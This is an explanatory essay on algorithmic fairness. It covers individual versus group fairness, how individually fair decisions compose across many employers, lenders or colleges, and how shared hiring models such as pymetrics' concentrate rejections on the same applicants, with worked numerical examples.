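# Can a decision system that is fair to each individual still be unfair across a population?

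## What do individual fairness and population-level fairness mean?

Algorithmic fairness is a field of computer science, law and philosophy that studies when automated decisions about people, such as whom to interview or lend to, are fair. Much of its literature considers a single system used once, but many people are assessed by the same system repeatedly. Suppose Maya applies to ten employers that all buy their screening software from the same vendor. The software assesses Maya and people like her the same way each time, and all ten employers reject her. None of them has treated her worse than a comparable applicant. This leaves open whether the ten rejections taken together are unfair.

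In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied the records of pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and appetite for risk. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1. A score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend", which in high-volume hiring usually leads to rejection. The company reused an applicant's game results for any other client they applied to within 330 days, so a second employer's score was based on the same games as the first.

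Real people have had complaints like Maya's. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) retells the writer Cathy O'Neil's account of Kyle Behm. Firm after firm rejected Behm, who eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm. It had seemingly detected a mental health condition and marked him down for it. If so, each rejection was open to objection on its own, regardless of how many there were. Maya's case leaves out the penalty for a health condition in order to isolate the effect of repeated rejection.

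### Fairness between two people

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives the best-known account of what makes a decision procedure fair to individuals. Its principle, individual fairness, is that people who are similar for the task at hand should get similar chances of each outcome. Making this exact requires a similarity metric, a function that takes two people and returns the distance between them, meaning how much they differ in the respects that should matter for the decision. A distance of 0 means they don't differ in those respects, and 1 can stand for the greatest possible difference. In this framework, a decision rule assigns each person a probability of each possible outcome. The rule is individually fair if, for every pair of people, the distance between their two sets of probabilities is no greater than the distance between the people.

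For a yes-or-no decision this becomes very simple. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, write it in this form:

|p_u − p_v| ≤ D(u, v)

Here p_u and p_v are the chances that persons u and v get a yes, and D(u, v) is their distance on the metric. (The general version adds up the differences in probability over all outcomes and halves the total. With two outcomes, the chances of a yes and the chances of a no differ by the same amount, so the halved total is just that amount.)

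Suppose Maya and another applicant, Tom, are 0.1 apart on the metric. If Tom has a 0.70 chance of an interview, Maya's chance has to be between 0.60 and 0.80. A rule that gave her 0.45 would break the condition, because the gap of 0.25 is larger than 0.1. If they were 0.9 apart, the same rule would satisfy the condition for this pair.

This condition is more demanding than consistency. A system with a hard cut-off is consistent, since the same file always gets the same answer. But if the cut-off is 0.50, an applicant who scores 0.49 has no chance and one who scores 0.51 is certain to pass, even though the two may be nearly alike. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) note in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* that where applicants vary continuously, the only yes-or-no rules without randomness that meet the condition are those that give everybody the same answer. A rule can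 avoid the problem by drawing lots near the cut-off, so that the chance of a yes rises gradually with the score. Dwork and colleagues build randomness into their framework.

The condition also limits only how much chances differ between people, not how high or low those chances are. Giving everyone the same chance always satisfies it, even if that chance is zero. Suppose the vendor's rule raises chances gradually with score, as the condition requires, and Maya's score is so low that her chance is zero at all ten employers. Each of the ten decisions is still individually fair, because people close to her on the metric have chances close to zero.

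Ben-David and colleagues argue that a notion of fairness is individual because a small set of people is enough to prove a violation. Two are enough for the condition above, since a rejected student can point to a friend from the same school who got in with lower grades. Maya has no such friend, so any case she has must rest on something other than a comparison with one other applicant.

### Who supplies the similarity metric?

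How well the formula works depends on the metric D, which somebody has to provide. Dwork and colleagues expected that a regulator would typically impose the metric or a civil rights organisation would propose it, and that it would be public and open to continual revision. They did not want fairness to depend on trusting the firm that makes the decisions. They could point to rough metrics already in use, such as credit scores for loans and combinations of grades and test scores for college admission. But they conceded that justifying the assumption that a proper metric would be available was among the most challenging parts of their proposal.

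Moral disagreement is one reason it is hard to define who counts as similar. Dwork and colleagues thought machine learning could help estimate who resembles whom within one demographic group, but comparing people across groups may take human judgment. One philosophy of affirmative action holds that test results understate the potential of people who grew up with fewer resources, so the strongest members of a disadvantaged group should be treated as similar to the strongest members of the advantaged group, whatever their raw scores. Someone who rejects that view will choose a different similarity metric. Both people can then apply the formula correctly and reach opposite verdicts on the same employer. Ben-David and colleagues write that the definition "outsources" the problem of saying what is fair to the task of finding the right similarity function.

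Missing information is another part of the problem. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, observe that in many realistic settings the metric will not be a simple function of the data the learning system has about people. For example, two applicants may each have a two-year employment gap for reasons that should distinguish them, but their files may record only the gaps.

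Each kind of decision needs its own metric, since two people can be similar as drivers but very different as accountants. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, calls this need the most significant barrier to using individual fairness in practice. She proposes asking a "human fairness arbiter", a qualified and fair-minded person, a limited number of questions about who is similar to whom. An algorithm uses the answers to work out distances from a few representative individuals, and a further procedure extends the result to people the arbiter has never considered. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) describes a related attempt in criminal justice, where researchers collected people's judgments about predictions of reoffending and tested several algorithms for recovering a metric from them. Both approaches assume that people already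 have a reasonably stable metric in mind. A company's claim that its hiring system is individually fair therefore depends on whose metric it uses.

### Fairness between groups

Group fairness requires a chosen statistic to be equal, or close, across demographic groups, and it needs no similarity metric. The simplest choice is the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who are approved. Equality of selection rates is called statistical parity. Other versions compare only people with the same qualifications. Equal opportunity, for instance, requires that a qualified person's chance of approval not depend on race or gender. Statistical parity is appealing largely because an auditor can check it from ordinary records of who applied and who was approved.

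The usual measure in US employment law is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. If an employer passes 60 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.45 / 0.60, or 0.75. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the law against job discrimination. Under its guidelines (2024 edition), enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of "adverse impact".

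This is a warning sign with exceptions. A smaller gap can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. Bommasani and colleagues therefore require both a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference on a standard test. The example above meets both conditions. With 12 of 20 and 9 of 20, the ratio would again be 0.75, but with numbers that small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

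The rule's future is in doubt. The eCFR's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) were still part of the federal code in June 2026, but according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the commission has since sent a proposal to rescind its guidelines to the White House for review. The ratio will remain a useful measurement even if it loses its legal standing.

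Computing the impact ratio requires deciding which applicants to pool. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a vendor that recommends only men for jobs as doctors and only women for jobs as nurses. Across all jobs, the selection rates for men and women might match, and the impact ratio would then show no disparity. They argue for computing the ratio separately for each position.

Individual fairness and group fairness can each hold without the other. Dwork and colleagues describe firms that interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but take less care to invite the best of them. The interview rates match, but a strong candidate who was passed over has good reason to complain. Dwork and colleagues also prove how much selection rates can differ between groups when every pair of people passes the individual fairness test. For a yes-or-no decision with distances between 0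 and 1, the largest possible gap equals the "earthmover distance" between the groups. This is the smallest average distance, measured on the metric, that members of one group would have to move for their distribution to match the other group's. If that distance is 0.2, an individually fair rule may select 60% of one group and 40% of the other. The impact ratio is then 0.67, well below the four-fifths threshold, though no two applicants can show that the rule mistreated either of them.

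### Three complaints about the pattern

Population-level fairness concerns the whole pattern of outcomes across people, decision-makers and time. The most familiar complaint about such a pattern is that rates differ between groups, like the 60% and 40% just described. A single employer can produce unequal rates in one round of applications.

Maya's complaint is that the same people are rejected over and over, which can happen even when selection rates are equal across groups. Imagine 100 men and 100 women who all apply to the same ten employers, each of which passes 50 men and 50 women. The impact ratio is 1 at every employer. If all ten pass the same 50 men and the same 50 women, the other hundred people are rejected everywhere, but an auditor who checked the employers one at a time would find nothing to report. The rejected hundred need not share a race, a sex or any other characteristic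 that discrimination law recognises.

Gaps can also grow over time. Suppose two applicants are 0.1 apart on the metric, and their chances of getting a job are 0.55 and 0.45. The first happens to get the job and gains a year's experience. When both apply for a better job, the metric correctly puts them 0.3 apart, so their chances could differ by 0.3, triple the original gap, and still satisfy the rule. Each decision follows the rule at the time it is made. This is a feedback loop, a process in which decisions change the people or the data on which later decisions are based.

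Dwork and colleagues, who defined individual fairness, called their approach "local" and remarked that "local solutions do not, taken together, solve the global problem". Dwork and Ilvento later proved that systems built from individually fair parts can fail to be individually fair.

### Rejected everywhere, or left without a place

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, and polyculture means that they use different algorithms or judgments. Hedden and Raghavan reason mostly about the pure case, where one algorithm makes every decision of a given type, but actual markets are less uniform. At pymetrics, a few dozen models were each used for positions at more than one company, so someone who applied to two positions that shared a model would get the same score twice. More often, the models differed but drew on the same games.

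Systemic rejection occurs when every decision-maker that assesses a person rejects them. The number of applications matters because this definition also includes someone who applied once and failed, which is unremarkable. The definition also depends on what counts as a rejection, which in the pymetrics records is a "do not recommend" at the screening stage, before any recruiter has looked at the applicant.

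A person is left without a place if they have no job, loan or seat after all offers are settled. This is different from being screened out by every model. Someone screened out by all of a vendor's models may have found work with an employer that never used the vendor, and someone who passes every screen can still end up with nothing. In an example adapted from Hedden and Raghavan, two firms have one job each. One ranks three candidates Ana, Ben, Carl, and the other ranks them Carl, Ben, Ana. The firms hire Ana and Carl, so Ben has no job, although both firms thought well of him and neither ranked him last.

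An employer can let as many applicants through a screen as it has time to interview, but it can hire only as many as it has jobs. So it matters whether one cares about passing the screen or getting a job, and philosophers disagree about which. Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the pymetrics study, argues in other work that an applicant has had a chance at a job only if the algorithm's score guarantees that a human will consider the application. Hedden and Raghavan reply that passing a screen is often worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, particularly if that person never learns of it. Creel's view implies that one should count the people no recruiter considered, while Hedden and Raghavan's implies counting those who end up without work.

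## Can fair decisions add up to an unfair whole?

Individually fair decisions can add up to an unfair whole, even when no two decision-makers share a model. A single such decision can leave a gap between groups. When separate organisations each apply their own criteria, several such decisions can leave two similar people with very different prospects.

### How wide a group gap can one fair decision leave?

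The limit that Dwork and colleagues proved on the gap between two groups' selection rates comes from averaging over pairs of people, one from each group. Suppose three applicants in one group have scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, three in another have scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the distance between any two people is the difference between their scores. Pairing the applicants in order matches 0.6 with 0.4, 0.7 with 0.5, and 0.8 with 0.6. The members of each pair are 0.2 apart, so under an individually fair rule their chances of selection can differ by at most 0.2. The gap between the groups' selection rates is the average of the gaps within the pairs, so it can't exceed 0.2 either. The same reasoning works for any pairing of the two groups, and the tightest limit is the smallest average distance that any pairing gives, which is called the earthmover distance.

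A fair rule can reach this limit. The simplest one here selects each applicant with a probability equal to their score. The groups then have selection rates of 0.7 and 0.5, so the impact ratio is 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

The limit applies to the difference between the two rates, but the impact ratio divides one rate by the other. This matters when an employer selects few applicants. Suppose an employer sets each applicant's chance of an interview by subtracting 0.6 from their score and treating negative results as zero. The first group's chances are now 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and everyone in the second group has no chance. Any two applicants' chances still differ by no more than their scores do, so the rule is individually fair. The difference between the group rates has fallen to 0.1, but the impact ratio is zero.

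Dwork and colleagues describe a case in which the groups are much further apart. The metric, which follows something like credit scores, divides people into two clusters. People are very close to others in their own cluster and very far from those in the other. In a population of 1,000, the lower cluster contains 90 of the 100 minority members and 90 of the other 900 people. If a lender shows a better loan offer only to the upper cluster, 10% of the minority sees it, compared with 90% of everyone else, even though the lender has treated similar people alike.

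A lender that wanted to get rid of minority customers could exploit this arrangement, though it may seem reasonable if people in the upper cluster are more likely to repay. The lender could show the lower cluster a hostile message instead of the ordinary offer. This would drive away 90% of the minority and only 10% of everyone else, while still treating similar people alike.

### Is such a gap unfair?

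The answer depends largely on what caused the difference in scores. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two kinds of fairness do not conflict in principle, but seem to because people apply them with different, unstated assumptions about causes.

Suppose a college admissions panel concludes that adversity lowers one group's scores on the SAT, a US admissions test, by an average of 100 points. The panel can build this conclusion into the similarity metric by treating an applicant from that group with 1500 points as similar to an applicant from the other group with 1600, or it can require equal selection rates. Both policies rest on the same belief about the cause of the difference. If the panel decides instead that the difference reflects applicants' own choices, it can compare raw scores or adopt a group measure called equal calibration,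 which requires predicted chances of success to match actual success equally well in both groups and lets selection rates differ. On Binns's account, measures conflict when they rest on opposite beliefs, so raw scores conflict with equal selection rates, and adjusted scores conflict with equal calibration. Two group measures can conflict for the same reason.

Suppose the 0.2 difference between the two groups in the six-applicant example above comes entirely from unequal opportunity. Adding 0.2 to each of the second group's scores before measuring distances makes the groups match exactly, so the earthmover distance is zero and every individually fair rule selects them at equal rates. If only half of the difference comes from unequal opportunity, the adjustment is 0.1, and individual fairness still permits a gap of up to 0.1 in selection rates.

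Binns concedes that such assumptions are hard to establish and politically contentious. So although a rejected applicant with a higher raw score can no longer complain of inconsistency, they can still deny that the adjustment was justified.

A different objection is that treating similar people similarly isn't enough for fairness, whatever the metric. In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher imagines a system that advises a college to deny every application. Everyone gets the same treatment, but applicants who could have succeeded there can rightly complain. In another of Fleisher's cases, the designers of a system that scores people's risk of reoffending raise every score by the same large amount for no reason. Any arbitrary change that worsens everyone's outcome equally would produce another such case.

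Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, treats the condition as at most necessary for fairness, not sufficient. On that reading, only a fair system that violates the condition would be a counterexample, not an unfair system that meets it. This reading seems more defensible, though it means that a system can meet the condition and still treat people unfairly.

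Eva still doubts that the condition is usable, because nobody has a principled way to choose a measure of how similar two individuals are. Eva prefers to compare groups, which avoids that judgment. One such test, base rate tracking, requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to equal the difference between their actual rates of the predicted outcome, such as defaulting on a loan. But if a lender swaps the scores of a reliable and an unreliable borrower from the same group, the test misses it because the group's average doesn't change. Eva replies that other group measures, such as error rates, would reveal the problem if the lender did this to many people. But a single borrower whose score was swapped could still have good reason to complain.

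Even under the weaker reading, combining fair decisions can produce a system that breaks the condition.

### Competing for the same person

Dwork and Ilvento studied composition, which means combining several decisions into one system whose overall outcome matters to the person. One of their main examples is a web page with space for a single advertisement.

Suppose two users, Nina and Ruth, are equally well suited to an advertised job, so their distance on the job metric is zero. Nina is much more likely to buy groceries online. A grocery company has a 0.8 chance of bidding to show Nina an ad and a 0.2 chance of bidding to show Ruth one. This is individually fair if their distance on the grocery metric is at least 0.6. The employer has a 0.5 chance of bidding for each of them. The grocery company pays more, so it wins whenever both bid.

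If p is the chance that the grocery company bids for a user and p′ is the chance that the employer does, the user's chance of seeing the job advertisement is (1 − p)p′. This is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for Nina and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for Ruth. Ruth is four times as likely to see the advertisement, although the employer treated the two women identically and the grocery company had a legitimate reason to treat them differently.

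Changing the tie-breaking rule would not solve the problem in general. If the website tossed a coin whenever both companies bid, Nina's chance would rise to 0.3 and Ruth's to 0.45, still a gap of 0.15 between equally qualified people. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks and any tie-breaking rule, some individually fair decision rules become unfair for at least one of the tasks when the tasks compete. The theorem excludes trivial metrics, under which any two people are either identical or as different as possible.

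Some evidence comes from real advertising. Dwork and Ilvento cite work by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker on ads for careers in science and technology. The advertiser intended the campaign to be gender-neutral, but it reached men and women unevenly because other advertisers competed heavily for certain demographic groups.

To explore how often violations might occur, Dwork and Ilvento also simulated 100 students who could be invited to either a seminar or a free pizza lunch held at the same time, but not both. They drew each student's suitability for the two events at random and trained an individually fair rule for each event. When the seminar always took priority, 23% of pairs of students had chances of a pizza invitation that differed by more than the metric allowed. Across the different ways of settling ties, between 14% and 42% of pairs were in violation for each event that could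 lose out. The average excess was small, between 0.03 and 0.07, but the largest excess in a simulated group was typically between 0.12 and 0.41. Because the population was invented, these results show only that violations need not be rare or tiny.

People can also compete for the attention of one decision-maker. Dwork and Ilvento imagine a bank that uses a fair system to sort loan applicants by their probability of repayment. Its loan officers see only these categories, not the applicants' names, but their software lists applications by surname. If the bank has a limited number of loans, applicants named Adams or Alvarez do better than those named Zhang or Zou.

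Fair selection can be impossible when candidates arrive one at a time. Suppose a firm must fill one vacancy, has to decide on each candidate immediately, and doesn't know how many will come. It has to hire the first candidate, in case nobody else turns up. A second, equally good candidate would then have no chance. Dwork and Ilvento prove more generally that no procedure can select a fixed number of people fairly when the number of candidates is unknown and an adversary can choose their order.

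### When one acceptance is enough

A student usually needs only one college place, and a borrower only one loan. Dwork and Ilvento therefore ask whether people's chances of at least one acceptance satisfy individual fairness, a property they call "OR fairness". If the colleges decide independently, a student's chance of at least one acceptance is 1 minus the product of the chances of rejection at each college.

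Suppose two students are 0.2 apart on the metric, and every college accepts the weaker one with probability 0.1 and the stronger one with probability 0.3. Each college is individually fair. After two applications, the weaker student's chance of a place is 1 − 0.9², or 0.19, and the stronger student's is 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. The gap is 0.32, which is more than the 0.2 the metric allows.

| Applications by each student | Weaker student's chance of a place | Stronger student's chance of a place | Gap |
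|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

At first the stronger student gains more from each extra application, so the gap widens. After about five applications the stronger student is almost certain of a place and has little left to gain, while the weaker student's chance keeps rising, so the gap shrinks. From the sixteenth application on, it is back within the limit.

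Students may not apply to enough colleges for the gap to narrow. Dwork and Ilvento expect them to apply to perhaps five or ten, where the gap is widest in this example. Dwork and Ilvento think systems with many repeated decisions, such as online advertising, are less likely to have this problem, provided nobody is systematically excluded.

Systematic exclusion changes the result. Suppose Maya's ten employers had decided independently, and each gave her no chance and gave an applicant 0.2 away from her a chance of 0.2. After ten applications, the other applicant has a 0.89 chance of at least one acceptance, and Maya still has none. More applications would widen the gap. Although no single employer treated the two applicants too differently, the 0.89 gap across all ten is too large for applicants who are only 0.2 apart.

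OR fairness survives when each college is individually fair and gives every student at least an even chance of acceptance. After two applications to identical colleges, the gap between two students equals the original gap multiplied by 2 minus the sum of their chances. If both chances are at least one half, the multiplier is at most 1, so the gap can't grow. For example, students with chances of 0.5 and 0.7 end up with 0.75 and 0.91, and the gap falls from 0.2 to 0.16. Dwork and Ilvento prove more generally that if a set of colleges is fair taken together and gives everyone at least an even chance of at least one acceptance, the set stays fair after adding another individually fair college that gives everyone at least an even chance.

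Competitive hiring rarely meets this condition, because an employer that interviews one applicant in ten cannot give everyone a 50% chance. Dwork and Ilvento allow several decision-makers to count as one for this purpose, but only if the group as a whole is fair. In the table's example, the weaker student first reaches a 50% chance after seven applications. By then the gap between the two students' chances is about 0.40, which is too large for the seven colleges to count as a fair group.

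More decision-makers can also narrow gaps between groups. In *Systemic Fairness*, Ray, Padmanabhan and Bouayad (2023) simulated 1,000 borrowers, about half of them from a group with lower average creditworthiness. They compared the share of creditworthy applicants who were approved in each group. The difference was smaller with two lenders in the market than with either lender alone. A second lender with a lower threshold gave rejected borrowers another chance.

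This is compatible with Dwork and Ilvento's results. Under their formula, a second application narrows the gap between two people whenever their chances add up to more than 1. Many creditworthy borrowers would have a good chance at either lender, so they may well meet this condition. In markets where most applicants fail, such as those for popular jobs, a second application is more likely to widen the gap.

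The examples so far assume that everyone applies equally often. Application fees, poor advice and lack of time can keep some students from applying as often as others, so two identical students can have different chances of a place. Ray and colleagues tested this effect in a larger simulation, with 100,000 borrowers and 20 lenders. When everyone applied to all 20, most people got a loan somewhere and the gap between groups was small. The gap widened when members of the disadvantaged group applied to only three lenders chosen at random, while everyone else still applied to all 20. It narrowed again when they chose their three from the more lenient half of the lenders.

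### When a person needs every answer to be yes

Some outcomes require several acceptances in a row. Dwork and Ilvento describe ten students with the same academic record, all admitted to the same university. Two can pay the tuition themselves, and eight need help with some or all of it. The aid office has limited funds and gives every student the same chance of a full package. If that chance is 0.4, the first two can certainly attend, and each of the other eight can attend with a chance of 0.4. Each office has treated the ten students alike, but the outcome is unfair if academic merit is the right standard for who gets to attend.

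High chances don't provide the same protection when an applicant must pass every stage of a selection process. If one applicant has a 0.9 chance of passing each of two independent stages and another has a 0.5 chance, their chances of passing both are 0.81 and 0.25, so the gap grows from 0.40 to 0.56. Hiring usually combines both patterns, since an applicant must pass every stage at an employer to get an offer but needs only one offer.

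### Equal group rates that don't last

Group fairness can also fail when decisions are combined. In Dwork and Ilvento's example, every member of one group has a 0.75 chance of acceptance. In the other group, half the members are certain to be accepted and half have a 0.5 chance. Both groups average 0.75, so a single decision satisfies statistical parity. After two independent applications, the average chance of at least one acceptance is 0.9375 in the first group and 0.875 in the second.

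This happens because a second application does nothing for people already certain of acceptance. It helps the first group more, since all of its members have something to gain. Two groups with the same average chance can therefore end up with different outcomes if chances are more spread out in one than in the other.

In this example, the lack of parity is arguably harmless. The impact ratio is 0.93, and individuals' chances are closer together, since the lowest has risen from 0.5 to 0.75 and the highest is still 1. Dwork and Ilvento treat it as a technicality, in which a group test finds a disparity although individual fairness holds. But the same arithmetic can produce a serious gap. Suppose everyone in one group has a 0.5 chance of acceptance by each employer, while half of the other group is always accepted and half never is. Each employer accepts 50% of each group, so its impact ratio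 is 1. After ten independent applications, 99.9% of the first group has at least one acceptance, compared with 50% of the second.

A group test can also miss a problem that competition creates. Dwork and Ilvento consider an employer whose job advertisements reach too few women because household goods companies outbid it for new mothers. Suppose half of the qualified women are new mothers and the employer is always outbid for them. It reaches half of the qualified men but only a quarter of the qualified women. To correct this, it bids more for all women until it reaches every qualified woman who is not a new mother. It now reaches half of the qualified people of each sex, which satisfies a test of parity between men and women, but no new mother sees the advertisement. The employer may be unable to detect this because it may lack data on who is a parent, and the law may forbid it to collect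 any.

### How far do the theorems reach?

The theorems prove that for any non-trivial metric, some individually fair decision rules combine into an unfair system, but they don't prove that most do. Dwork and Ilvento believe that this happens often in practice, partly because organisations want to distinguish strong applicants from weak ones and so tend to use as much of the permitted difference in chances as they can. This is plausible, but their own numerical evidence is the invented example of the seminar and pizza lunch.

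The results also assume a known metric and, for the college example, that the same metric applies to each decision and to the overall outcome. The second assumption is open to objection, because if each college is three times as likely to accept one student as another, overall chances of 0.51 and 0.19 may be a fair result. But a student mainly needs a place somewhere. If the difference between the two students justifies a gap of only 0.2 in their chances of a place, it doesn't matter to the weaker student that several colleges together produced a larger one. People who accept the same arithmetic can therefore disagree about whether the system is unfair, depending on whether they accept this assumption.

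An auditor can also make the opposite mistake, because a rule that looks unfair alone may compensate for another part of the system. In Dwork and Ilvento's example, a school's football team chooses its players before orchestra auditions, and anyone who makes the team can't join the orchestra. The orchestra might have to favour talented footballers among those who audition so that equally good musicians have equal chances overall.

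The most important assumption is independence. Multiplying the chances of rejection is correct only if, given a student's chances, one college's decision is unrelated to another's. Colleges that read the same essay, or employers that buy the same score, may not decide independently. When decisions are positively correlated, more people are rejected everywhere than the multiplication predicts.

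## How does a shared model concentrate rejections on the same people?

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same ten employers, and each employer rejects 40% of them. If the employers decide independently and every applicant has the same chance of rejection, the chance that all ten reject a given person is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001. On average, about one person would be rejected by all ten employers in every ten hiring rounds of this size. If the employers instead use one deterministic model with the same cut-off, they all reject the same 400 people.

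| Rejections received | Applicants, with independent employers | Applicants, with one shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 600 |
| 1–3 | 376 | 0 |
| 4–6 | 563 | 0 |
| 7–9 | 55 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 400 |

In both cases, applicants receive four rejections on average and each employer rejects the same number of people, so an employer could not tell from its own rejection rate which case it was in. But the difference matters to applicants. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* that a first acceptance is usually much more important than a second.

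The table counts rejections at the screening stage. The number of people who end up without work depends on how many jobs there are, and Hedden and Raghavan stress that sharing a model need not change that number.

### Why individual fairness allows it

Rejections can be just as concentrated as these 400 even when every employer satisfies individual fairness perfectly. The concentration therefore doesn't depend on a hard cut-off treating two nearly identical applicants differently.

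Suppose all 1,000 applicants are equally suitable and the ten employers choose by lottery, each rejecting any given applicant with probability 0.4. Each employer could draw its own lots, or a vendor could draw one random number between 0 and 1 for each applicant and send it to all ten employers, which reject anyone whose number is below 0.4. Every applicant has the same chance at every employer either way, but the expected number of applicants rejected by all ten is about 0.1 with separate lotteries and about 400 with the shared number. Individual fairness limits only how far two people's chances may differ within one decision, so it doesn't restrict how closely one person's results match across several decisions.

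Using a shared random number satisfies OR fairness, which independent decisions can violate. The two students with chances of 0.1 and 0.3 at each college had overall chances that were too far apart after two independent applications. If both colleges instead use the same random number for each student, and accept the student when that number is below their chance of admission, the second application adds nothing, so the overall chances stay at 0.1 and 0.3, a gap the metric allows. Both students are worse off than they would be with independent colleges, but comparing them with each other doesn't show this, because both lose the benefit of a second application.

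### Partly correlated decisions

Most pairs of employers are neither fully independent nor identical. If two employers each reject a share r of the applicants, the share that both reject is

r² + ρr(1 − r)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two decisions, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they always match. The formula rearranges the definition of correlation, which is covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations. For two yes-or-no decisions with the same rejection rate r, the covariance is the share of people both reject minus r², and the product of the standard deviations is r(1 − r).

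| Correlation | Both reject, if each rejects 40% | Both reject, if each rejects 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 81% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 86% |
| 0.75 | 34% | 88% |
| 1 | 40% | 90% |

The right-hand column is closer to competitive hiring. There, correlation raises the share of people with two rejections from 81% to 90%, so the share with at least one acceptance falls from 19% to 10%. Nearly half of the people who would have been accepted somewhere are now rejected by both employers. Correlation can also be negative, if one employer tends to like the people another dislikes. With 40% rejection rates and a correlation of about −0.67, nobody would receive two rejections.

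The r² term is the two-employer case of the independence baseline, the rate of systemic rejection expected if decision-makers kept their rejection rates but decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues explain it by imagining three randomly chosen applicants, each applying to a different firm. The baseline is how often all three would be rejected, while the observed rate is how often one person who applied to all three firms is rejected by every one. If the firms reject 30%, 40% and 50% of applicants, the baseline is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6%.

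Harsh or inaccurate decision-makers will often reject the same person by coincidence, so researchers need to correct for this. Otherwise, a market of very selective employers would always look more correlated than a market of lenient ones.

### Where the correlation comes from

The most direct cause is employers using the same vendor. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) explains that this happens because few decision-makers have the resources to build their own automated systems. Even if employers set different cut-offs on a shared score, their decisions remain closely linked. Suppose the three firms above all use one ranking and reject the bottom 30%, 40% and 50%. All three then reject the same 30% of applicants, five times the baseline of 6%. Separate models can also produce correlated decisions if they use the same information about a person, as many pymetrics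 models did with an applicant's stored game results.

Different firms' models can reject the same people because the models share training data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes a small group of qualified people who happen to be missing from a shared dataset. If no record shows that people like them succeed, every model trained on that dataset may reject them, even if it is accurate overall. If the group makes up one in 1,000 of the population and the dataset contains 1,000 randomly drawn records, the chance that nobody from the group is included is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 5,000 records, the chance falls to 0.7%.

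If ten employers each collected their own 1,000 records, the chance that all ten datasets contained no one from the group would be only about 0.005%. A single shared dataset of 10,000 records would be just as unlikely to leave the group out. Sharing data is therefore less of a problem when it gives every employer access to more data than when they all rely on one small or unrepresentative sample.

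Cohen and colleagues separate errors that come from the sample from errors that come from random choices made during training. The difference affects whether ten models trained on one dataset give an applicant ten independent chances. Suppose a newly trained model has a 0.3 chance of rejecting a qualified applicant. If this is due to randomness in training, and the chance is 0.3 whatever the dataset, ten separately trained models will almost never all reject her. But if 30% of possible datasets cause every model trained on them to reject her, and the rest cause none to, her chance of ten rejections is still 0.3. An audit of one model at a time would find the same error rate in both cases.

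Decision systems can also share a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that developers adapt to particular tasks. If the foundation model fails to capture a difference between applicants, the systems built on it may all miss it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' errors matched more often when the models had the same developer or base architecture, and also when they were individually more accurate.

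Employers can reject the same people without sharing any technology, because they may have the same prejudice or need the same skills. Toups and colleagues analysed a set of skin images and found that the results of two dermatologists were more homogeneous than those of two machine-learning models. Replacing a shared model with human judgment therefore doesn't guarantee independent decisions.

### Real merit and shared error

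If ten hospitals reject an applicant for a surgeon's job because he has no medical degree, their decisions are perfectly correlated and all correct. Shared errors, however, can shut qualified people out of every job. Toups and colleagues imagine three companies and ten excellent candidates, where each company wrongly rejects two, an error rate of 20%. If all three reject the same two candidates, those two get no offers. If they reject six different candidates, all ten are still accepted by at least two companies.

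An independent assessor would probably also reject the would-be surgeon, and rightly, but would probably accept either of the two excellent candidates. Shared error is therefore more troubling than agreement on merit. An applicant's best protection against one employer's mistake is to apply to another, and people who should have been accepted lose that protection when employers share the same error.

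Agreement on merit also pushes systemic rejection above the simple baseline. If half of the 1,000 applicants are well qualified and have a 10% chance of rejection at each of the ten employers, while the other half are poorly qualified and have a 70% chance, each employer still rejects 40% overall. Even if the employers share nothing and judge each applicant independently, about 14 people on average will be rejected by all ten, more than a hundred times the baseline of 0.1 people.

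The correlation between any two employers in this example is 0.375. A partly shared model could produce the same correlation. Suppose all 1,000 applicants are equally qualified. For 375 of them, all ten employers copy a vendor's decision on each person, and the vendor rejects 40%. For the other 625, the employers decide independently. About 150 people can now expect all ten employers to reject them. Someone who compared employers only two at a time could not tell these situations apart.

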